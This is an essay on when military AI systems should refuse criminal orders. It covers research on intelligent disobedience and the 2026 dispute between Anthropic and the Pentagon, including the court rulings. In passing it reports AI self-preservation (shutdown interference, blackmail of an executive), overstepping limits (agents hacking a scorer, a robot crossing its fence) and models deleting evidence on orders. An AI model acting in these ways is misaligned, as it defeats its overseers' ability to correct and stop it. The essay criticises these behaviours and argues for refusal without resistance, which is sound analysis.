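Research on disobedient machines has mostly dealt with civilian life. The standard example is the guide dog, which learns to ignore the command "forward" when a car is coming. Computer scientists call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that artificial teammates should have the same ability, because a system that always obeys can be unhelpful or unsafe.

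Mirsky draws on a five-step model she developed with Peter Stone. The machine keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the goal of the immediate command, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan is consistent with both goals. If it finds a conflict, it asks the handler, proposes another plan or, if necessary, overrides the command.

Inferring the plan goes beyond checking a single order. Mirsky imagines a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. The robot recognises this and proposes another route early. Similarly, a logistics system ordered to move prisoners into a warehouse might connect that order with a planned strike on the same building.

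This kind of foresight could uncover crimes that a commander has divided into innocent-looking tasks, but it makes the machine harder to predict. A commander can learn which orders a machine refuses, but he cannot easily learn which lawful orders it will refuse because of what it predicts he will do next. A guide robot's wrong prediction makes its handler walk a little further, whereas a logistics system's wrong prediction may leave prisoners under shellfire because it would not move them. A suspicion about a plan is therefore a much better reason for the machine to ask a question or alert headquarters than to refuse.

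Mirsky also describes how disobedience grows with a machine's autonomy. A simple assistant suggests a correction that the user can reject. A more autonomous system ignores an unsafe command, as the dog does at the kerb, or briefly takes control, as when the dog pulls its handler away from an obstacle. A system with full autonomy under constraints might break them, as in Mirsky's example of a warehouse robot that crashes through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent might reject its whole mission.

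Armies could let a machine refuse an order, as a guide dog refuses to step off the kerb into traffic, without letting it exceed its orders, as a robot does when it crosses a boundary to prevent an explosion. Crossing the boundary may be admirable in a warehouse, but an armed drone that left its assigned area because it judged the reason good enough would alarm both commanders and humanitarian organisations.

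A guide dog disobeys its handler to protect him, so he has good reason to want a dog that will disobey. But a military machine that refuses to kill prisoners protects people whom its commander may regard as enemies. Many commanders would support such a refusal when they are calm, though they may not be grateful when it stops them.

### Who may override a refusal?

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should always give its reasons for refusing, and that people should be able to have the last word in at least some cases, depending on those reasons. A user may override a refusal that protects only himself, such as a medical robot's objection to a risky operation that the surgeon thinks necessary. He may not override a refusal that protects other people nearby, because they have not agreed to the risk.

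Slavkovik and colleagues, however, would let users override a machine's refusal to do something illegal. They regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they think users who understand what they are doing and accept liability should be able to make a machine break a rule. Users would first have to identify themselves, show that they have authority and discuss the reasons for the rule in a structured dialogue. For example, a passenger on the way to a hospital could override a robot taxi's refusal to make an illegal U-turn.

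An order to shoot prisoners is illegal and endangers others. Under the rules Slavkovik and colleagues describe, it could go ahead as an illegal order once an officer accepted liability, but as a danger to other people it could not go ahead at all. They do not say which rule would prevail. An army could not use the danger rule unchanged, because almost every order to fire a weapon endangers someone. A military version would have to forbid overrides when the order would harm people whom the law protects, such as prisoners, the wounded and civilians who are the intended target.

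Making a commander accept liability for an override is also a weak safeguard in war. Liability deters a taxi passenger, who can expect a fine, but a commander who orders a massacre has usually decided that nobody will punish him, and a head of state may be immune. A signed override would still be useful evidence afterwards, and having to sign might deter an officer who has doubts. In disputed cases, such as whether a strike is proportionate, letting the commander override the refusal and recording his name would keep the decision with the person the law holds responsible for it.

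Slavkovik and colleagues also distinguish three ways to build such a machine, and the differences matter to a commander who wants to know what it will do. The simplest refuses a fixed set of commands. This is easy to justify and learn but not robust, because a command just outside the set gets through. The second applies a sequence of checks once a threshold is reached, such as a sign that a command may break a rule. The third learns from experience which commands deserve scrutiny.

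Their illustration of the threshold approach is a car that stops letting people drive at night after too many accidents. The rule is sensible for a car, but a drone that became more reluctant with each questionable order would behave differently in June than it did in its March acceptance tests. An army that valued predictability would start with the fixed set and be very cautious about anything that learns in the field.

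### Refusal and resistance

Many people who would let a machine refuse an order would not let it resist the person who gave the order. Resisting goes beyond leaving an action undone to interfering with what people do next, for example by deceiving them, disabling another weapon that would obey, or preventing them from shutting the machine down.

The main reason to draw the line there is that people can recover from a mistaken refusal. They can use another weapon, examine the machine's reasons or replace it. If a machine wrongly classifies its commander as a criminal and locks him out, he can't correct the error, perhaps in the middle of a battle. False alarms are already a serious problem for refusal, and they would do much more harm here.

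The soldier's duty has a similar limit, since Rule 154 does not require him to arrest or attack his superior. But some of the most admired acts in this history went further. When Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter at My Lai, he told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if they shot at the villagers he was trying to save. Anyone who approves of what Thompson did has to explain why a machine should not do the same.

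The best reason not to let a drone do what Thompson did is that people can know so little about the machine. Thompson had seen the bodies, his own life and career were at stake, and others could question him afterwards and judge his reasons. An army that allowed its drones to turn on its own soldiers would have to be sure that every copy would do so only in a case as clear as his, and no test described so far comes close to showing that. A drone could achieve part of what Thompson did, with much less risk, by hovering over the village, broadcasting what it saw to higher headquarters and refusing to help with the killing.

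A machine can also go beyond its orders for reasons unrelated to conscience. For example, a group of AI agents given a cyber-security exercise might break into an outside company's systems to find out how the exercise is scored.

The agents exceed their authority in pursuit of other goals, and no one has ordered a crime for them to refuse. This matters for resistance because a machine built to act against a criminal commander needs permission to go beyond its orders, and testers may be unable to tell whether it would use that permission only against criminals.

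Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, is more sympathetic to machines that defy people. He argues that safety testing treats obedience as a substitute for ethics, and he sees early signs of moral reasoning in two well-known experiments. In one, the testing group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down. In seven of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown. In the other, the AI company Anthropic told its model Claude to promote American industrial competitiveness and gave it access to a fictional company's email. Claude discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and tried to blackmail him.

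These are poor examples of conscience. Nobody asked o3 to do anything wrong, and only the rest of a maths exercise was at stake. Boland accepts that training which rewards finished tasks may explain its behaviour. Claude's written reasoning did mention harm to American interests, but blackmail is a crime, and a model that commits one because its mission seems important would be dangerous in any army. Rivasseau's models failed in the opposite way, by deleting evidence of a violent crime because their boss told them to. A model's readiness to defy or obey people doesn't show that it can tell when it ought to refuse.

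Boland's criticism of the tests is more persuasive. He points out that it is easier to measure whether a model follows instructions than whether it was right not to, and that companies have little incentive to say publicly when a machine ought to disobey. Machines trained to pass a test that marks every refusal as a failure would learn to obey even an order to shoot prisoners. Military testers would need to include orders that the machine must refuse, followed by orders to shut down, because a machine that rightly refuses to fire must still let people switch it off.

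If a machine always obeys an order to stop, a commander can commit a crime by stopping it, for example by switching off the drones guarding a camp just before a militia arrives. Devitt raises a milder version when she asks whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help civilians on a stranded ship, and whether its commander should answer for doing nothing. In such cases, the machine can record and report the order before shutting down. That would not save the people in the camp unless someone acted on the report quickly, but a machine that ignores orders to stop is a greater danger to everyone else.

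### Limits declared in advance

Much of the commander's objection would disappear if he could learn what a machine will refuse to do, as he learns a missile's range. If a missile has a range of 40 kilometres and the target is 60 kilometres away, he uses another weapon and does not accuse the missile of disobedience. On this argument, he could treat a machine's refusal to strike hospitals as another known limit.

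Devitt's proposal for "advance control directives" shows how an army might declare such limits. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they do and don't want in case they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander would prepare and sign a military directive before deploying an autonomous system, to cover periods when nobody can intervene. The directive would describe the system, the missions and conditions the directive covers, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what.

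The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. The simulation would slow down fast events, such as a cyber attack, so that he could consider each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a months-long undersea patrol, to hold his attention. Devitt thinks this planning should cover what systems will not do as much as what they will do. She argues that if an autonomous weapon is ever justified, it should have such a directive, but she does not recommend any particular weapon.

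The comparison with range works well for some limits and badly for others.

| Limit in the directive | Can the commander tell beforehand whether it will apply? |
|---|---|
| No strikes inside mapped zones | Yes, by comparing the coordinates with the map |
| No attacks outside a set period | Yes |
| No killing of prisoners | Yes, he knows whether he is ordering it |
| No attack on anyone who surrenders | No, it depends on what people do when the machine arrives |
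| No attack if expected civilian harm is excessive | Only roughly, since the machine's estimate may differ from his |

In the river crossing, the commander could have known that the drones would not attack guns with farm workers beside them, but not that farm workers would be there. The declared limit still lets him plan for that possibility by sending a drone to look before the boats leave, or by preparing smoke and artillery in case the drones hold fire. A gun's range also varies with wind and cold, and gunners account for this with tables drawn up from repeated firing. An army could draw up similar tables showing how often a machine refused in fog, in towns or without a radio link, but it would have to redo them after every software update.

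Declaring a machine's limits doesn't stop an enemy who learns them from exploiting them. He can move his guns into a protected zone, just as he can stay beyond a missile's range. Secrecy would delay this, but he could work out much of the list from the public law of war and from watching where the drones don't shoot. The commander must rely on ordinary remedies, such as using other weapons or going to a superior who can change a limit that is stricter than the law.

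Devitt also takes seriously a warning from medicine. Advance care directives have been used for decades, but much evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter to patients. Illness does not follow the scenarios people discussed, and decisions near death change quickly. She expects war to be at least as unpredictable, and recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind about the agreement. This argument suits a system with fixed rules but is less reassuring for one built on a language model, which may interpret the same sentence differently when the situation changes.

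A directive therefore needs a rule for situations it did not foresee. For an attack, the machine could hold fire and request instructions, or just hold fire if it has no radio link. This would prevent some lawful strikes, but the commander would know the rule and could plan for it. For defence against incoming missiles, the commander might choose the opposite rule.

He would also have to understand what he was signing. Devitt argues that a commander who receives partial or misleading information cannot be fully responsible for the result, and she warns of people who become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a complex system they did not really control. If the manufacturer wrote a directive of several hundred pages and the commander signed it the night before an operation, the army could blame him for the result even though he would have had very little control over it.

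The commander may be the one giving the criminal order, and a commander who writes a machine's limits can also leave them out. So his directive should be able to add refusals but not remove the machine's refusal to kill prisoners. Limits he cannot remove have to come from someone above him.

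## Who decides which orders a machine will refuse?

When a soldier receives an order, he decides for himself whether it is plainly criminal. For a machine, other people make most of that decision beforehand, by choosing what to train into it, how to test it and which refusals a commander may switch off. They may do this years before anyone gives the order. The armed forces, the legislature and the company that trains the model could each write the rules on which orders it refuses.

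| Author of the rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The armed forces | They know military operations, and already write rules of engagement and review weapons | They would be writing a check on their own orders |
| The legislature | Voters elect it, and the executive cannot repeal its laws alone | It is slow, and relies on the executive to apply what it enacts |
| The company | It knows how the model fails and can train it | Nobody elected it, and it can change its policy |

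If an army sets its own rule for which orders its machines refuse, the rule would work well against a rogue captain, because his generals usually want to stop him, but it would do little against a government that wanted the refusals removed.

A legislature has a better claim to bind the government. The US Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, and Congress used that power to enact the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Congress would use the same power to pass a statute on which orders military machines must refuse.

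The company that develops a general-purpose model has the weakest claim to decide which orders the model will refuse. But the company currently has a great deal of influence, because the military receives the model with whatever refusals the company gave it. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over that influence in public and in two courts.

### Two uses that Anthropic excluded

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

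The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

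Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would label the company a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he thought could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused and noted that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations under two statutes followed on 3 March.

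### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth insulted Anthropic and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but the accusation rests on a serious principle. Voters choose the president, Congress and the courts can check him, and officers answer to the law and their superiors, whereas a company's executives answer to its owners. If executives can rule out an operation that the law allows, they are making a decision that belongs to people the public can remove.

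A supplier's restrictions also make operations harder to plan. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibition. No commander could rely on that during a missile attack. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but officials could reasonably dislike having to ask the company.

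Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a vendor supplying essential software while keeping control over lawful military uses. The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If one company's model plans a mission, another's translates intercepted messages and a third's ranks targets, three lists of prohibitions apply to the same operation, and any of the companies could change its list or be sold.

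The Pentagon also argued that the dispute concerned things it did not intend to do. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the law already addressed Anthropic's concerns, and a private company should not add to it.

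### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the government, not a company, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He gave a different reason for each prohibition.

He excluded autonomous weapons because current models were too unreliable and would endanger American troops as well as civilians, much as a manufacturer might refuse to certify an aircraft for weather it cannot fly in. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but it did not accept.

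Amodei objected to mass surveillance on the basis of values, even if it was lawful. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

The reliability argument is easier to reconcile with democratic control, because it concerns what the supplier knows about its own product. Still, a buyer can test the product and decide to accept the risk, as armies do with experimental equipment. The Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives is strongest on surveillance, where Anthropic asked for a limit that Congress had not enacted. Anthropic could reply that nobody has to sell a tool for every lawful purpose.

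Anthropic also argued that the government could easily have ended the company's supposed veto by switching suppliers, without applying any label. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon make the switch.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes".

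OpenAI relies on other layers of protection to reconcile the two. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs the safety software around them itself, and involves staff with security clearances. It says it is not supplying models without safety training. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

The contract restricts the Pentagon less than the red lines suggest. It bars the Pentagon from letting the system run autonomous weapons by itself, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, and its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it, but today's policy is already permissive.

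OpenAI's better safeguard is technical. It argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on the device itself, which its agreement does not provide. This would prevent a drone from using the model after losing its radio link. But a drone that stayed connected could in principle still take instructions from a model in the cloud, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its software and staff to detect this.

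On 2 March the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance that covers commercially bought data. The ban applies to "intentional" use and "deliberate" tracking, so it does not clearly cover a model that collects more information on Americans than its user intended, which Anthropic had also worried about.

The Decoder, a technology news site, judged that "all lawful use" leaves plenty of room for interpretation. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi calls such language highly unusual, though Hegseth's January order was meant to make it standard.

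### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an interim ruling for the company in March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

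In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The Pentagon's whole justification was four pages long. Its officials had told Anthropic "we are very close here" the day after designating it, and the government was discussing using the company's newer model, Mythos. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

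In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would perform when needed. He rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not the company's opinions.

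MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat.

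Both rulings stand for now. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader measures, while the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts under the second statute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

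On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

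### A contract limit is not a refusal

Public argument about the case often confused contract limits, which bind the customer but don't change the machine, with trained refusals, which change what the machine does and need no contract.

| Kind of limit | What happens when an officer asks for something it forbids | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | The model may still comply; the company can end the contract if it finds out | Both parties, by agreement |
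| Monitoring software around the model | It can block the request, if its operator has given it that power | Whoever runs the software |
| Refusal trained into the model | The model declines, though perhaps not every time | Whoever can retrain the model |

Anthropic's two prohibitions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were contract clauses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not enforce them by technical means and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The monitoring software on Claude Gov recorded only risk scores, which Anthropic could not read. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not alter it or shut it down.

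The best-known refusal in the case involved a different product, the commercial version of Claude. In 2025 it declined some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission.

Katsas was considering future versions of the model. Anthropic trains each one, so it could turn a clause into a trained restriction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after installation, and that the court thought the company's control over training and possible updates was enough. Lin found that the Pentagon tests every new model before use, which partly answers this concern. Tests would catch a frequent refusal but could easily miss one that depends on an unusual situation.

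Oddly, OpenAI's agreement gives the supplier more power during an operation than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs its safety software on its own servers, keeps "full discretion" over it and can update the programs that screen requests. If the Pentagon had mainly worried about a supplier changing a system in the middle of a war, it should have found OpenAI's terms harder to accept than Anthropic's. It is more likely that the clause itself mattered most to Hegseth, though the published terms do not prove it.

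The appeals court's reasoning could extend beyond the two prohibitions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that training Claude to decline tasks counted as "manipulating" it, and that the statute applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. Taken literally, this covers a model trained to refuse an order to shoot prisoners. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. A judge might well reject that finding if the only complaint was that the model would not commit murder. But a company cannot count on that when deciding how to train its next model.

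Seventeen former national security officials raised a similar worry in October, arguing that no developer can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

### What the companies' own rules cover

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. The edition published in January 2026 says that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies the argument from many hands to seizures of power.

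The constitution directs Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Legality alone does not settle the matter, because laws may fail to anticipate powerful AI or may change for the worse. This test is broader than the soldier's duty to refuse, which depends on whether the order is criminal. The constitution's comparison of Claude to a soldier concerns protesters at home, so it offers little guidance on the law of war.

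Claude may decline openly, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie, sabotage work or resist correction by the people legitimately responsible for it. A commander would want a similar line between refusal and resistance.

Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-access models. The company says it has specialised models that do not fully fit the document, and Claude Gov, which it built for national security customers, may be one of them. The public therefore does not know whether the military version has the same instructions about soldiers and protesters. This also complicates the appeals court's use of the constitution as evidence of how a model would behave in a defence system.

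OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by source, with the company's own rules at the top and the customer's below them. The December 2025 edition forbids the model to engage in illegal activity. It also states that OpenAI's models should never facilitate war crimes, genocide, torture or mass surveillance, and it applies those principles to all of the company's deployments, including those for military customers. As written, this is closer to the duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

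Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In Rivasseau's experiment with the fraudulent chief executive, some models from both companies protected the evidence and others deleted it. Neither document has an explicit rule for the hardest military case, an order that looks criminal but has a government lawyer's approval.

### Lawful according to whom?

The Pentagon asked to use Claude for every lawful purpose. This "any lawful use" clause is close to the rule for soldiers, who must obey lawful orders. On a plain reading, a machine that refused only unlawful orders, such as an order to kill prisoners, would satisfy the clause.

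The machine and the government may disagree about what is lawful, and inside the executive branch, the government's own lawyers usually settle such questions. A February 2025 executive order forbids federal employees to advance, as the position of the United States, any legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The same month, Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. If "lawful" means whatever these officials approve, the clause cannot stop a crime they approve.

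Government lawyers have got the law badly wrong before. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as that of serious injury, such as organ failure. Jack Goldsmith, the Harvard professor who now calls the boat-strike memorandum a golden shield, withdrew the opinion in 2004 while heading that office. For nearly two years, a machine that accepted the executive's reading of the law would have treated much of what the opinion allowed as lawful.

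Suppose a navy drone receives an order to kill sailors clinging to a wreck, together with a memorandum declaring that they are still combatants.

- If "lawful" means approved by the government's lawyers, the drone fires.
- If it means what a court would probably decide, the drone has to make a prediction with few military rulings to go on.
- If a statute lists killing the shipwrecked among the orders a machine must refuse, the drone refuses whatever the memorandum concludes about the law.

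A list is the most robust of these, though an official can still try to get around it by disputing the facts, perhaps by asserting that the men are signalling to an armed boat nearby. The drone's camera may help to test that claim, but it could not test a legal argument. That is a good reason for the list to use observable facts, such as whether a person is in the water and unarmed.

Military work is often secret, so a supplier may never learn that a government has breached its contract, and a court would hear any dispute too late to stop the attack. A "lawful use" clause therefore works as a way to divide responsibility only when the company and the government both mean to obey the law. To protect against a government that does not, someone outside the executive has to define at least part of "lawful use" in advance.

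### Buying only machines that refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use AI agents in high-stakes roles only if their designers have built them to comply with core criminal and constitutional law. A government could do this most directly by buying only military agents that refuse a stated set of criminal orders, even from the head of the agency buying them.

A rule like this would give suppliers legal cover. If the law required the refusals, a defence secretary could hardly treat them as a supplier's unwanted interference. The rule would also address much of the Pentagon's complaint, since the state would set the limits and they would be the same for every company.

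The first objection is that the executive can waive a rule it made for itself. Hegseth changed the department's standard contract terms with one memorandum, and a successor could change them back just as quickly. Only a statute would last, but a president could veto it or interpret it narrowly. Congress could respond by refusing to fund agents that fail the test and by having someone outside the Pentagon report on compliance.

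The rule would also have to cover use and modification as well as purchase, because an army can remove refusals by retraining a model it has on its own computers, or one whose developer has published its internals. There is demand for this. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for a military AI company, wrote about both measuring and eliminating refusals.

Testers would need to certify that an agent reliably refuses manifestly unlawful orders, which current tests cannot establish. Officials might buy agents that pass an easy test and treat the certificate as permission to remove the people who check orders.

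Military planners will add that rivals may not put the same limits on their own machines. This is a serious concern for proportionality and other close judgments, where a cautious machine could lose a battle, but it matters little for the killing of prisoners. Armed forces that already forbid their soldiers to kill prisoners give up no lawful advantage when their machines refuse too.

### What Congress has done

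Congress has so far asked mainly for information. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes two reporting requirements. The defence act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The act for 2025 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

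These requirements would let the committees notice if the Pentagon loosened its policy, but only after the change, too late to prevent it. Neither covers what a system must refuse. Congress could extend the annual report with little extra effort to include which criminal orders each system refuses, who can switch the refusals off and how often anyone has done so.

In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House proposed a bill to bar federal money for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not become law. Critics could call the bill unnecessary because American policy already keeps people involved in nuclear decisions, but supporters could reply that a president can change that policy without Congress.

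The bill would keep a person in control of the launch, which guards against a machine that acts without an order. It would not address the danger in this dispute, which is that the person in control gives a criminal order and the machine obeys.
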